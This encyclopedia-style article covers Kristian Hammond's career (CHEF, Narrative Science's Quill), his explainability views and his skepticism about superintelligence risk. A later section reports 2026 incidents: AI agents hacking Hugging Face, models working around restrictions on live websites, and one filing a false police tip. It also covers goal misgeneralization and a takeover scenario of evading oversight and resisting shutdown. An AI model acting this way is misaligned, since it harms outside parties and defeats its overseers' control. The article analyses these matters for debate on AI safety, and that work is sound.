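# Kristian Hammond on superintelligence and AI safety

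## Hammond's career and the programs he built

Kristian Hammond is a computer scientist at Northwestern University who has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1980s. He co-founded Narrative Science, a company whose software turned tables of data into written reports, and he directs the Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI), a research hub that studies the harms of AI. He expects machines to become at least as intelligent as people. He also thinks that fears that they will turn on humanity are misplaced, and that the harms of systems already in use deserve more attention.

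In this debate, superintelligence means a machine far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In an interview that McNulty (2014) published as *Why AI Isn't Going to Kill You Or Steal Your Job*, Hammond uses the phrase "complete AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as a person. This is a less demanding standard than superintelligence, since a machine that only matched people would meet it.

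Hammond studied philosophy at Yale and planned to go to law school. He had taken one computer science class when Chris Riesbeck, a fellow member of a local science fiction club, suggested that he try working as a programmer. After nine months of programming, he chose computer science over law, according to *Riding the AI Wave* (Morris, 2025), a profile in Northwestern's alumni magazine. He earned his doctorate in computer science at Yale in 1986, set up an AI laboratory at the University of Chicago, and moved to Northwestern in 1998. In 2010 he and a Northwestern colleague, Larry Birnbaum, launched Narrative Science. Salesforce bought the company in 2021 and put its technology into Tableau, a program for charting business data. CASMI launched in 2022 in partnership with the Digital Safety Research Institute of UL Research Institutes. Hammond has also advised the United Nations Institute for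 Disarmament Research on autonomous weapons, and he directs Northwestern's master's program in AI. He advises developers to care less about "cool tech" and more about whether an application improves its users' lives.

### CHEF and the early systems

Hammond's thesis concerns planning, the problem of finding a series of steps that will reach a goal. The usual planning program of the time built each plan from elementary steps by applying rules. It planned for one goal at a time, merged the results, and discarded the plan after use. In *Case-based Planning*, Hammond (1986) proposed treating planning as remembering. He argued that a surgeon recalls a similar operation and changes what needs changing, rather than working out each operation from first principles. Hammond's planner therefore keeps its old plans, filed under the goals they satisfy and the problems they avoid. It also keeps its repairs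 and its failures, and files the failures under the features of a situation that predict them.

He built the idea into a program called CHEF, which wrote recipes for Szechwan cooking. If a user asked for a stir-fry of beef and broccoli and CHEF had no such recipe, it would retrieve the closest one in memory, beef with green beans. It would then adapt that recipe by replacing the beans with broccoli and adding a step to chop the broccoli.

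A simulator then tests the new recipe using cause-and-effect rules that Hammond wrote by hand. Under those rules, beef releases liquid as it fries, and the liquid collects in the pan and makes the broccoli soggy as it cooks. The user wanted crisp broccoli, so the plan fails.

CHEF next works backwards through the rules to explain the failure in abstract terms: a side effect of one step (the liquid) spoiled a condition (a dry pan) that another step needed at the same time. Because this description doesn't mention beef or broccoli, it is also useful for failures outside cooking. Hammond attached a short list of repair strategies to each such pattern. One is to add a step that removes the side effect, but CHEF has no step for dealing with liquid in a hot pan. Another is to separate the two steps. This works, so the new plan is to fry the beef and broccoli separately and combine them at the end.

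CHEF then stores the repaired recipe with a note of the features that led to the problem. A later request for chicken and snow peas has the same features (a meat that gives off liquid, a vegetable that should stay crisp, a single pan), which trigger a warning before CHEF chooses a recipe. CHEF then searches for a plan that avoids sogginess and retrieves the repaired beef and broccoli recipe to adapt.

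CHEF can learn from a single failure because its causal rules identify the features that mattered, but someone has to write those rules. It ran its recipes in a simulator, so it could discover only failures that followed from what Hammond had programmed into the simulator. A real kitchen would have produced others. Later researchers in the same tradition built a planner, had people cook its recipes with real food, and stored the results.

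At Chicago, Hammond applied the approach to military logistics under a contract that ran from 1991 to 1994 and led to his report *Case-Based Reasoning for Deployment Transportation Planning*. He also worked on opportunistic planning, in which a program sets aside a goal it cannot yet meet, records the circumstances that would make it possible, and resumes it when those circumstances occur. In his work on stabilizing environments, an agent keeps its surroundings orderly so that it can go on using its old plans, as a person does by always returning the cups to the same cupboard.

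Hammond's next programs helped people find things. He and Robin Burke built the FindMe systems, which let users start from an example and say what they disliked about the results. One of these, the restaurant guide Entree, let a user name a favourite restaurant in another city, see its closest equivalent in Chicago, and then ask for something cheaper or quieter. Watson, unrelated to IBM's later system of that name, used the document on a user's screen to compose search queries and fetched related material without the user having to ask. News at Seven assembled a short television-style bulletin from web material, with animated presenters. Buzz picked out emotional passages from blogs and had animated figures read them aloud.

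### How Quill turned a table into a story

Narrative Science grew out of a student project. Around 2009 John Templon, a sportswriter with a physics background, and Nick Allen, a computer scientist turned journalist, wrote StatsMonkey, a program that produced baseball reports from a game's statistics. Levin reports in *Sportswriting Is Monkey Business* that the program's byline was "The Machine". In May 2010 Hammond, Birnbaum and the two students applied for a patent on the method, and the application describes the steps in more detail than the company's publicity ever did.

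In an invented example, the Wildcats trail 3–2 in the eighth inning when a batter named Diaz hits a two-run double, and they win 4–3. The input is a table of the game's plays and scores.

The program first computes facts that the table does not contain. One is win probability, the chance that a team in a given position will win, based on past games. If the double raises it from 25 to 80 percent, and no other play moves it by more than 10 points, the double is the turning point. The program also computes the leverage index, which measures how much a play could have changed the game. This helps identify missed chances, such as a strikeout with runners on every base, that a search for large changes in win probability would not find.

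The next step is to choose what matters. In *System and method for using data and angles*, Birnbaum, Hammond and colleagues (2013) describe a library of "angles", which are story patterns like "rout" or "come-from-behind victory". Each angle has conditions that the data must meet and a score for importance, for instance from 1 to 10, but contains no sentences. In the Wildcats' game, "rout" fails because the margin was one run. "Come-from-behind victory" passes with, say, an 8, and "heroic individual performance" passes with a 6 because of Diaz's figures.

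The program orders the angles by their scores, so the comeback comes first and Diaz second. With each angle, it includes the facts that made the angle pass, such as the deficit, the double and the final score. It chooses the words last and might produce "Trailing 3–2 in the eighth, the Wildcats won 4–3 on a two-run double by Diaz."

The software also chose its words based on the data. Hammond told the New York Times, in a passage that Digitopoly's *What CAN'T computers do?* (2011) reprints, that it might call a lopsided victory a "rout" rather than a "win". The software used the same method for business reports, where the turning point might be a move from loss to profit and the angle might be "beat expectations".

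Quill, the company's commercial product, needed a lot of human preparation. Hammond told J-Source, a Canadian journalism site, that writers and journalists configured its tone and language. Quill also needed a map of the things in each subject and how they were related. For baseball, these included pitchers, hitters, strikes and runs. Hammond called this an "old-school AI" strategy when he spoke to Communications of the ACM for *Algorithmic Authors*. That article opens with Quill's report of a children's baseball game in California in April 2015, in which the winning pitcher allowed two runs in 2⅓ innings, struck out four, walked two and gave up no hits.

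A parent with the scorebook could check every one of those numbers. This is the method's great merit, and researchers who moved on to systems that learn to write from examples kept sports reports as a test for the same reason. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (2017) introduced a large collection of basketball summaries paired with statistics, because one can reasonably judge such texts by how faithfully they match the database.

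### Machines that explain themselves

Quill explained data, and Hammond wanted AI systems to explain their own reasoning too, in language that the people who depend on them can follow. He argued this most fully in a Computerworld column, *Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Its main rule is that nobody should deploy an intelligent system without being able to explain its reasoning. He wanted users to know what data a system needs, what decisions it will make, and what reasoning supports those decisions, but he did not ask them to understand the algorithm in detail.

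Hammond also ranked three degrees of openness. The best systems explain a conclusion and its alternatives, and they let a user raise something the system left out. A program that flags a vendor for fraud should give the features behind the alert and the reason each one points to fraud, and it should be able to answer the question "What about X?" A lesser system can pick out the relevant features and show how they fit together, without presenting the user with ten thousand pieces of evidence. The minimum is a record of the reasoning that analysts can inspect afterwards. A system that offers none of these may still tag faces in holiday photographs, where little is at stake, but Hammond thinks it should not assess mortgage applications, however accurate it is.

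Hammond's company, Narrative Science, sold machine-written explanations, so readers might suspect that he argued for transparency because it was good for business. He replied that the causality runs the other way, and that the company existed because its founders thought transparency essential. That may well be true, but his motives have no bearing on whether the rule is a good one. The mortgage example supports the rule because a rejected applicant who gets no reason cannot contest the decision or do anything about it.

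In 2015 Hammond wrote a short book for Narrative Science, *Practical Artificial Intelligence for Dummies*, aimed at business readers. He told the technology site Built In Chicago that the "hype, fear and confusion" around AI called for a straightforward account of it. In *Narrative Science's AI Beliefs*, one reader, tra38 (2015), drew from the book the view that an AI need only behave intelligently and need not think as people do. That view is in some tension with the column, because if only behaviour counts, a convincing explanation is just more good behaviour, whether or not it matches what went on inside the AI.

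Wording can easily create a mismatch, even in Quill's kind of work, where the facts behind a story pattern are the same facts that appear in the text. James Kotecki of Automated Insights, a rival firm, warned in *Algorithmic Authors* that changing a single word can create a factual error. If the invented report had credited the win to Diaz alone, it would have claimed more than the table shows, since a relief pitcher may have done as much to secure it.

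The danger is greater with a system that explains its own decisions, because the part that writes the explanation may not be the part that decides. Imagine a bank whose model turns down an applicant mainly because of her postcode. A separate module looks for traits common among rejected applicants and reports that her income was low for the size of the loan. That explanation is clear and plausible, and her income was low, but it is wrong about the cause. When she finds a better-paid job and applies again, the model still rejects her because of her postcode.

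Hammond's scheme includes a way to catch this. His "What about X?" question is in effect a test of whether the decision changes when only the income is changed. A record of the actual computation is better still. His headline rule lacks this safeguard, because a bank could satisfy it with a fluent explanation that nobody had checked. Fluent explanations also affect users. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a test ride that Upol Ehsan, a researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, took in a self-driving Uber. A screen showed passengers the road as the car detected it, with hazards in orange and red and safe zones in blue. Ehsan thought the screen was meant to calm them.

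### The news forecasts

In September 2011 Hammond made the prediction that journalists still associate with him. Somebody had suggested that a computer program might win a Pulitzer Prize, the leading American award for journalism, within 20 years. Hammond expected it much sooner. "In five years", he told the New York Times, "a computer program will win a Pulitzer Prize", and he would "be damned if it's not our technology" (quoted in Built In's *Narrative Science in the NYT*, 2011). In April 2012 Wired published his estimate that computers would write more than 90 percent of news in 15 years, according to Northwestern University's *Wired Magazine Features Computer Journalism Start-Up Narrative Science* (2012).

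He meant the first one seriously. When a Canadian radio host asked him in 2012 whether he had been cheeky, he answered "not at all". J-Source quoted him as saying, "If I am wrong, I'm wrong about the timing." He reasoned that a program could find a story in data too large for any reporter to get through.

No program had won the prize by September 2016. That February, the New York Times had reported that Hammond now regarded it as a worthy but "more distant" goal, in an article reproduced in Northwestern University's *NY Times Spotlights Hammond's Narrative Science*. By then, Narrative Science had moved most of its business outside the news. Its 70 customers were mainly in fields like finance and consulting, and included Credit Suisse and Deloitte. Hammond told NBC Bay Area that financial firms were attractive because they had the data, needed reports, and "can write checks".

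His reasoning about data has held up better than the date he predicted. Two of the winning entries in 2024 used machine learning to search through too much material to review by hand. The Invisible Institute in Chicago used it to sort police misconduct files, and the New York Times used it to look for bomb craters in satellite images of Gaza. Reporters did the reporting and writing for both.

The other forecast falls due in 2027, counting from the Wired article, and its meaning depends on what counts as news. Automated Insights had produced more than a billion pieces by 2015, many of them recaps of fantasy football games for a single reader each. Hammond also liked to talk of writing for "an audience of one". If such pieces count as news, machines may have passed 90 percent long ago, and the forecast has very little bearing on journalism. If news means what newsrooms gather and publish, human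 writers would have to shrink to a small minority by next year for the forecast to come true. The company with the most to gain from that had left journalism for banking a decade earlier.

Critics of automated journalism mostly complained that it was dull and narrow in range. The Swedish researcher Christer Clerwall gave readers a story by Automated Insights' software and a Los Angeles Times reporter's story on the same topic. *Algorithmic Authors* reports that they found the software's version more informative and more trustworthy, but also boring. Columbia Journalism Review similarly found that an automated report of Apple's earnings had all the facts an investor would want but was not very enjoyable. The narrow range was the more serious limit, because a program that works from tables cannot interview anyone or judge whether a source is lying, and a good deal of prize-winning journalism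 consists of such work.

The patent gives reason to doubt J-Source's suggestion that a robot might have the advantage of objectivity because it could never be left-wing or right-wing. Someone has to write the library of angles and decide how to score importance, and choosing which fact leads a story is plainly an editorial decision. With automation, people make that decision in advance and the program applies it to thousands of stories.

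### Work and jobs

Hammond told McNulty in 2014 that AI would take over work without eliminating jobs. Software would do the routine reporting that nobody enjoys, and the analysts who used to do it would look for something new in the data. "We get smarter because it gets smarter", he said.

Automating some of people's work is different from eliminating their jobs, but it can still lead to job losses. If software takes over the routine summaries that fill half of ten analysts' time, their employer can keep all ten and get twice the analysis, or keep five and get the same amount as before. The choice depends on how much analysis the employer wants to pay for. An investment firm that buys Quill already has people writing its reports who could be displaced, unlike the children's baseball league, which had no reporter.

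In Morris's 2025 profile, Hammond still described AI as a partner and not a replacement. Ayse Guvencer, a reader of the magazine, wrote in to say that this was not what people were experiencing, and cited a 13 percent fall in work for recent graduates. Guvencer gave no source for the figure, but such a fall could happen without layoffs. If the employer with ten analysts keeps them all but stops recruiting, Hammond could correctly say that AI has taken no job from anyone who held one, but graduates looking for a first job as an analyst would still have fewer openings.

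## Why Hammond thinks fears of superintelligence are overblown

Hammond gave his fullest argument about dangerous machines in the 2014 interview with McNulty, in which he also said that AI would take over work, not jobs. He began by complaining that almost everyone he talks to thinks a machine as intelligent as a person is impossible, but becomes terrified when somebody mentions machines killing us. Hammond thinks such a machine is possible and does not share their fear.

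Hammond argues that such machines are possible because people are "causal beings" and computers "live in the same causal environment". If physical causes produce thought in a brain, nothing in principle stops other physical causes from producing it in a machine. He concluded that we will have machines at least as intelligent as ourselves, "maybe in my lifetime". The argument is a reply to people who think a mind needs something non-physical, but it doesn't help predict when such machines will arrive. Hammond was wise to say "maybe", since he had earlier promised a Pulitzer within five years.

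Hammond argues that a machine smarter than people would be safe because people will decide how to build it. Many others who dismiss the danger do so because they think such machines will never exist, but Hammond does not share that view.

### Ranking the goals

Hammond told McNulty that people who build AI have "complete flexibility" in what they build. He said a true AI will have a "goal structure", so its builders need only "make sure that one of the higher priority goals is don't kill everybody".

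This view comes naturally to Hammond, who wrote the recipe-planning program CHEF. CHEF stored its goals as explicit entries, such as including beef in a stir-fry or keeping the broccoli crisp. Hammond could read and add to these entries, and the program would check its plans against any he added.

Developers build today's models differently. They start with a network of billions of numbers and adjust them, using an enormous amount of text, until the network predicts the next piece of text well. Then they set it tasks, score the results and adjust the numbers again to favour whatever scored highly. Any goals the model acquires are spread across those numbers, so nobody can open a file, find a list of goals and move one to the top. A developer can write "never harm anyone" into a model's instructions, or train it on examples of refusing to do harm. Both help, but what the model does with the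 instruction still depends on its training. Kaste (2025) reported for NPR that some of those who fear superintelligence think machine learning has, for this sort of reason, made alignment (getting an AI system to act in people's interests) harder.

Training can also produce the wrong goal while seeming to produce the right one. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described a program they had trained to play a video game by rewarding it for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to play well. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same rewards throughout training, so the researchers couldn't tell from the scores which goal the program had learned. The same difficulty arises with a model that has behaved well in every safety test.

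Even if Hammond could have his list, someone would still have to decide what to write on it. Part of *Superintelligence*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published five months before the interview, is about machines that fulfil a goal to the letter in a way nobody wanted. In one example, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same point with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that this included his food.

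Later in the interview, Hammond gave an example himself. He said a third of American marriages now came from online dating, so algorithms were already influencing who had children with whom. If he were an AI, he "wouldn't blow everyone up". He would slip into the matching process, pair up nice, calm people, and keep the species calm forever. He was joking, but humanity would lose control of its future in this scenario even though the AI perfectly obeyed the rule against killing everybody.

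One could add a rule against secretly breeding people, but Russell worries that a very capable machine will find options the people who wrote the rules did not think of. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to ask and to let people switch them off.

The ranking also causes problems. If avoiding deaths takes strict priority over everything else, an AI that runs a delivery fleet will leave the vans parked, because every trip carries a small risk of a fatal crash. If avoiding deaths only has a large weight, the vans can go out, but a big enough benefit can outweigh a death. An engineer would probably set a level of acceptable risk, as people do for cars and medicines. With "all you need to do," Hammond skips the hard decision of how much risk to accept.

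### Fearing one's children

Hammond made a different argument on Press: Here, a Silicon Valley interview programme. NBC Bay Area quoted him as saying, "Being fearful of artificial intelligence is like being fearful of your children". Children might grow up smarter than their parents and turn on them violently, he said, but the odds are "pretty slim". To prevent it, parents tell them not to and raise them in surroundings that make violence "very hard".

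In one respect this fits modern AI better than the ranked goals do, because parents cannot write goals into a child either. They teach by example, instruction and reward, which is much closer to training a model than to programming CHEF, and they usually succeed.

Parenting works partly because evolution has given children a capacity for attachment and because they depend on their parents for years. A model has no evolved capacity for attachment, though it does learn from human writing, which contains plenty of kindness along with everything else. Parents also have good grounds for calling the odds slim because billions of children have already grown up, whereas nobody has yet raised a superintelligence.

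The analogy is weakest on the environment. A grown child who turns violent is surrounded by equally capable people, including police officers, and they are the main reason violence is hard to carry out. A machine far more capable than all of them would be better at finding gaps in its safeguards than its builders were at closing them. Ayse Guvencer, the reader who wrote in about Morris's 2025 profile of Hammond, raised this concern using Russell's term, the "gorilla problem". Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on human decisions because people are more intelligent.

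The stakes also differ. Parents can accept a small chance of raising a violent child because one such child can do only limited damage, but the same chance of human extinction would be far too high.

Even so, the second half of Hammond's remedy is sound. It is also less optimistic than the first, since you only need an environment that makes violence hard if telling the child might not work. AI researchers now make the same distinction. "Alignment" means getting a system to behave well of its own accord, and "control" means the limits and monitoring that are supposed to hold if alignment fails.

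### The incidents and warnings of 2026

In 2014 Hammond asked whether Quill, his company's report-writing software, was going to "explain someone to death." That was a fair question about a program that could only turn tables into text. But models in 2026 can run code and act on websites, and their developers have had trouble with both parts of Hammond's remedy.

That summer, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reported that some researchers thought the industry was moving faster than its safety measures. In September OpenAI announced six new cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). Later that month Reuters reported that OpenAI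 had shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short in alignment tests. In October Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Usually the model had worked around a restriction. One model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

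The computer scientist Cal Newport, who calls superintelligence a fairy tale, blames the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's recklessness. He argues that millions of software developers use such agents with few problems, but OpenAI added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released many of them into "poorly fenced digital wilds". He may well be right, but this doesn't help Hammond's argument, which relied on developers to contain their systems. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after disliking its test results is more encouraging, though it also means a leading developer tried to train a model to behave and failed.

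None of these incidents is evidence that a model wanted to hurt anyone. A model that gets round a block to finish a task is pursuing a goal its developers gave it while ignoring a limit they also cared about. Bostrom and Russell warned of this kind of failure, but these cases were small enough for people to notice the problem and stop the tests. Extinction would require much more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes a theoretical scenario in which a rogue AI evades oversight, copies itself, resists shutdown, and then develops a biological weapon or wrecks the infrastructure people depend on. The incidents make it easier to believe that a model could evade oversight, but they don't show whether any model could or would take the later steps.

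The people who think it could happen are relying on judgement. On September 9, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Anthropic's head of alignment publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told the BBC that 10 percent "seems a not unreasonable estimate". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes his remark alongside one from Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

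No record of past cases supports either the 10 percent or "pretty slim". Christiano's warning probably deserves more weight than the number, because he was giving up a more hopeful view that he had held for years. But nobody would call the odds slim if one child in ten killed its parents, so the number does show that Hammond and Hinton disagree about how likely the disaster is, whether or not they also disagree about how much a small chance of it should matter.

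### When to think about constraints

In the autumn of 2014 Elon Musk had called for regulators to oversee AI. Hammond thought this "absurdist" because there was no point in regulating something that was still only an idea. He was more worried about New York being underwater in 30 years. He said the time to ask about constraints would come as we got "closer and closer" to complete AI.

Hammond had a good case at the time, because nobody knew what such a machine would look like. A legislator who took his advice might have required every AI to carry an explicit list of goals with human life near the top. That law would have been useless for today's language models, which have no such list.

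The comparison with rising seas is weaker. Rising seas can be a more certain danger than superintelligence without making superintelligence a small one, and different people can work on each. Climate change is also an awkward example for anyone who recommends waiting, because people emitted much of the gas now raising the sea while the harm still looked distant.

Hammond would consider constraints if complete AI were getting close, and that can be checked. In June 2026, Anthropic published a report on AI systems that build better AI systems. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the report makes the remarkable claim that the next breakthrough, perhaps two years away, could produce a model that escapes human control entirely. Anthropic urged its rivals to join it in seeking international arms control for AI. By mid-September, Hiscott and Hendrycks report, the heads of leading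 AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

Some academics in Hammond's city remained unconvinced by fears of superintelligence. In ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago AI experts say concerns about humanity's demise are overblown* (2026), Dan Linna, who directs law and technology initiatives at Northwestern, said most experts would consider a truly threatening AI "many breakthroughs away". He cited no survey, and some of the people closest to the newest models had said the opposite days earlier. AI companies do benefit from making their products sound powerful, but companies rarely promote a product by asking for limits on it.

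By Hammond's own test, the time to consider constraints has come, and one can accept this without expecting a catastrophe. Hank Hoffmann, who chairs computer science at the University of Chicago, told ABC7 Chicago that the "cinematic version" of the threat was "very much overblown". He still saw some benefit in a slowdown, because AI can write software faster than people can verify it and nobody yet knows how to handle that.

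### The extinction statement

Hammond continued to treat the subject lightly for some years. In a 2016 op-ed for the technology site Re/code, he worried less about robots doing wrong than about the day they notice how often we fail to do right, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Hammond Pens Op-ed on Artificial Intelligence & Ethics*. The joke raises a real difficulty, since a machine that thought its morals better than ours might see no reason to obey us.

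In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a Scripps News report carried by 10News, Hammond called the idea that AI could wipe out humanity "shockingly overly dramatic" and a "distraction". He feared "us getting stuck in the world of Skynet", the murderous computer in the Terminator films, while nobody regulated systems that are biased or addictive or that cause depression. He said regulations for such systems were needed "today".

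Hammond called regulation absurd in 2014 but wanted it immediately in 2023. His positions were consistent, because he was first talking about machines that did not exist and later about products that people were using.

Hammond's doubts about extinction did not by themselves put him at odds with the statement. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it and then wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023) that he didn't believe AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI was a risk worth taking seriously, like pandemics, without panic. Hammond objected to making the risk a priority. His claim that such warnings are a distraction is also separate from his claim that the danger is remote. Even a real danger can draw attention away from biased software, and legislators responding to a false alarm can pass rules that happen to cover biased software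 too.

According to CASMI's news list, CBS News ran an interview with him that October under a headline with the claim that most AI-domination scenarios are "quite stupid". That claim didn't cover every scenario, and the following year Hammond himself named a loss of control as a real danger.

### The essays of 2024

In 2024 Hammond wrote a series of short commentaries for CASMI called "Notes on the News". One from April, *Anthropic CEO Comments on the AI Arms Race*, is about how to compare language models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in a CNBC interview that each model does some things well and others badly. Hammond agreed. One system may be excellent on basic facts and poor at conversation, and another the reverse, so asking how smart a model is means asking about "dozens of different dimensions".

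He wanted people to work out which tasks they could trust each model with. If intelligence has no single scale, it is also less clear what it would mean for a superintelligence to be "smarter than us." But a machine that was far better than people at breaking into computers, and no better than average at conversation, would still be dangerous. Uneven progress also makes Hammond's 2014 condition harder to apply, because there may be no particular day when complete AI is plainly near.

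In July he wrote "OpenAI's Quest for Artificial General Intelligence: Vision or Mirage?", a response to the company's five-step plan. The steps run from chatbots, through systems that reason, act and invent, to AI that can do the work of a whole organization. "Mirage" is a surprising word from someone who had said flatly that we will have complete AI, but he may doubt OpenAI's route and still expect somebody to get there. His later remark to Morris that chatbots do not reason suggests this doubt.

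Hammond's June essay, *The Open Letter*, complicates his position most. It responds to *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies. Hammond wrote that he had expected the letter to set out "the real dangers", which for him were bias and inequality, misinformation, and a loss of control over autonomous systems. He was baffled to find that it was about regulations and non-disclosure agreements instead.

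The letter does name Hammond's three dangers, in the same order, and adds extinction. Its opening lines list the entrenchment of existing inequalities, manipulation and misinformation, and the loss of control of autonomous AI systems, "potentially resulting in human extinction". He could fairly have complained that the signatories gave the risks one sentence and most of the letter to their right to talk about them. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who go public when other channels fail.

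Hammond also described the signatories as former OpenAI employees. Seven of the 13 were, but four still worked there and two came from Google DeepMind. Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter. Hammond urged the signatories to stand up like the rebels in the film *Spartacus*, who each claim to be the wanted man, and asked what they had to lose. Seven of them had signed by name. One of those seven, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left, at the risk of losing shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

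Hammond counts loss of control among the real dangers, so his concerns extend beyond harms that have already happened. He did not explain what he meant by loss of control. "Autonomous systems" could refer to weapons, on which he had advised the United Nations, or to self-driving cars.

Five months later, in Northwestern Now's *AI Is Fast. AI Is Smart. But Is It Safe?* (2024), he used similar language about something as ordinary as accepting the suggested words in a text message. He said that people who stop making decisions and wait for recommendations are "ceding control". He compared AI to another smart person in the room, who is welcome "as long as they join the conversation but don't dominate it". On this view, people may lose control gradually by giving it away, as in his joke about the dating algorithm. The two kinds of loss can also reinforce each other, since people used to accepting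 a system's suggestions are less likely to notice when it has got around a restriction.

Hammond's latest known statement on the dangers of AI is in Morris's fall 2025 profile of him, which came out before the incidents and warnings of 2026.

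## How Hammond explains language models and the harm they do

Hammond traces several of the harms that worry him to how language models predict text. Chatbots get their answers from these models, and he told Morris in 2025 that such systems look for "the most likely answer" rather than the right one.

### Likely answers and right answers

A model breaks text into short pieces, many of them whole words. At each point it assigns a probability to every piece that could come next, given everything before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text:

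P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Here w₁ is the first piece, and the vertical bar means "given". To write, the program picks a probable next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Hammond gives an example of how this can go wrong. Before a trip to New Orleans, he heard that a partial solar eclipse might be visible early one morning. He typed "solar eclipse March 2025" into an AI search engine and read that the moon would cover 82 percent of the sun in the afternoon. He was delighted until he realized that he would have heard about such an eclipse on the news. The answer described the previous year's eclipse, which he thinks came up because it had received more coverage.

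Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the model must fill in a time of day and then a percentage, without using the position of the moon. Most of the text it draws on concerns the 2024 eclipse, so it gives "afternoon" a probability of 0.7 and "morning" 0.2. After "afternoon" it gives "82 percent" a probability of 0.6, and after "morning" it gives the correct figure a probability of 0.3. The wrong answer then has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the right one 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The wrong answer is seven times as likely, and it reads well because its two parts fit together.

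Rosemary Caruk, who wrote in about Morris's profile, asked whether AI might make a statement simply because many websites have copied it. It might, because copies can make a model more likely to produce the statement, much as independent reports do, unless developers remove the duplicates.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *The Hallucination Problem*, an August 2024 CASMI essay, Hammond calls hallucination a feature, not a bug, because the same process produces both true and false sentences. He compares a model to a skilled copywriter who hasn't been told about your project. If the press releases are elegant but wrong, you give the copywriter better facts, not more training. One way to give a model better facts is to retrieve relevant documents and supply them to it, though Hammond says this "has its own issues". He prefers to have models "hallucinating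 the truth", as in Satyrn, a CASMI project that computes facts from structured data and has a language model put them into words. Quill did much the same with its own templates.

This is sensible advice for anyone with a good database. It helps less with the eclipse, because an AI search engine is already supposed to find the facts, and this one apparently used facts from the wrong year. Hammond also goes too far in saying that efforts to change the models miss the point. The formula doesn't determine where the probabilities come from. Developers can reward a model for correct answers and for admitting ignorance, which can make the right answer the likely one.

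### Mathematics and reasoning

In July 2024 Hammond told the New York Times that chatbots have difficulty with mathematics "because they were never designed to do it". Oman Observer's *Why AI often struggles with math* also carries the remark. He published an essay, "AI, Math, and Language", in August. UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes research by Xiaoyan Bai, Chenhao Tan and others into why even leading models failed at multiplying four-digit numbers.

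The product of 4,738 and 6,291 is 29,806,758. Few texts contain that product, so a model can't rely on having seen it. If it writes the answer directly, it must start with the leftmost digits, which depend on carrying from the right. If it writes out the intermediate sums first, each step is easy and becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one.

Hammond noticed the same thing with questions in words. In CASMI's *OpenAI’s Strawberry*, another August 2024 essay, he asked who was president when George Clooney was born. The first ChatGPT did badly because few texts connect Clooney with presidents. Later versions found the birth date (1961) and then the president (Kennedy), but still went wrong if Hammond told them not to show the first answer. He compared the models to the quick, intuitive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called fast thinking. He hoped that Strawberry,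 OpenAI's code name for a coming model, would add the slow, deliberate kind. He wrote that the "pivot point" would come when models "begin to teach themselves how to think".

OpenAI released Strawberry as o1 that September. Metz (2024) reported for Bloomberg that it would spend longer computing before it answered. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train it to work through problems in steps. That is at least close to Hammond's pivot point. His second essay on the model, in October, was titled "OpenAI's Strawberry Project Bridges the Gap Between Conversation and Reasoning".

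A year later he told Morris that chatbots "aren't reasoning" and "just hold words together". He may have had the simpler chatbots in mind, but by then ChatGPT included reasoning models. His evidence was that chatbots have trouble with questions about recent events, which is a gap in knowledge rather than reasoning. Someone back from a year in Antarctica might not know who the mayor of Chicago is but could still reason well.

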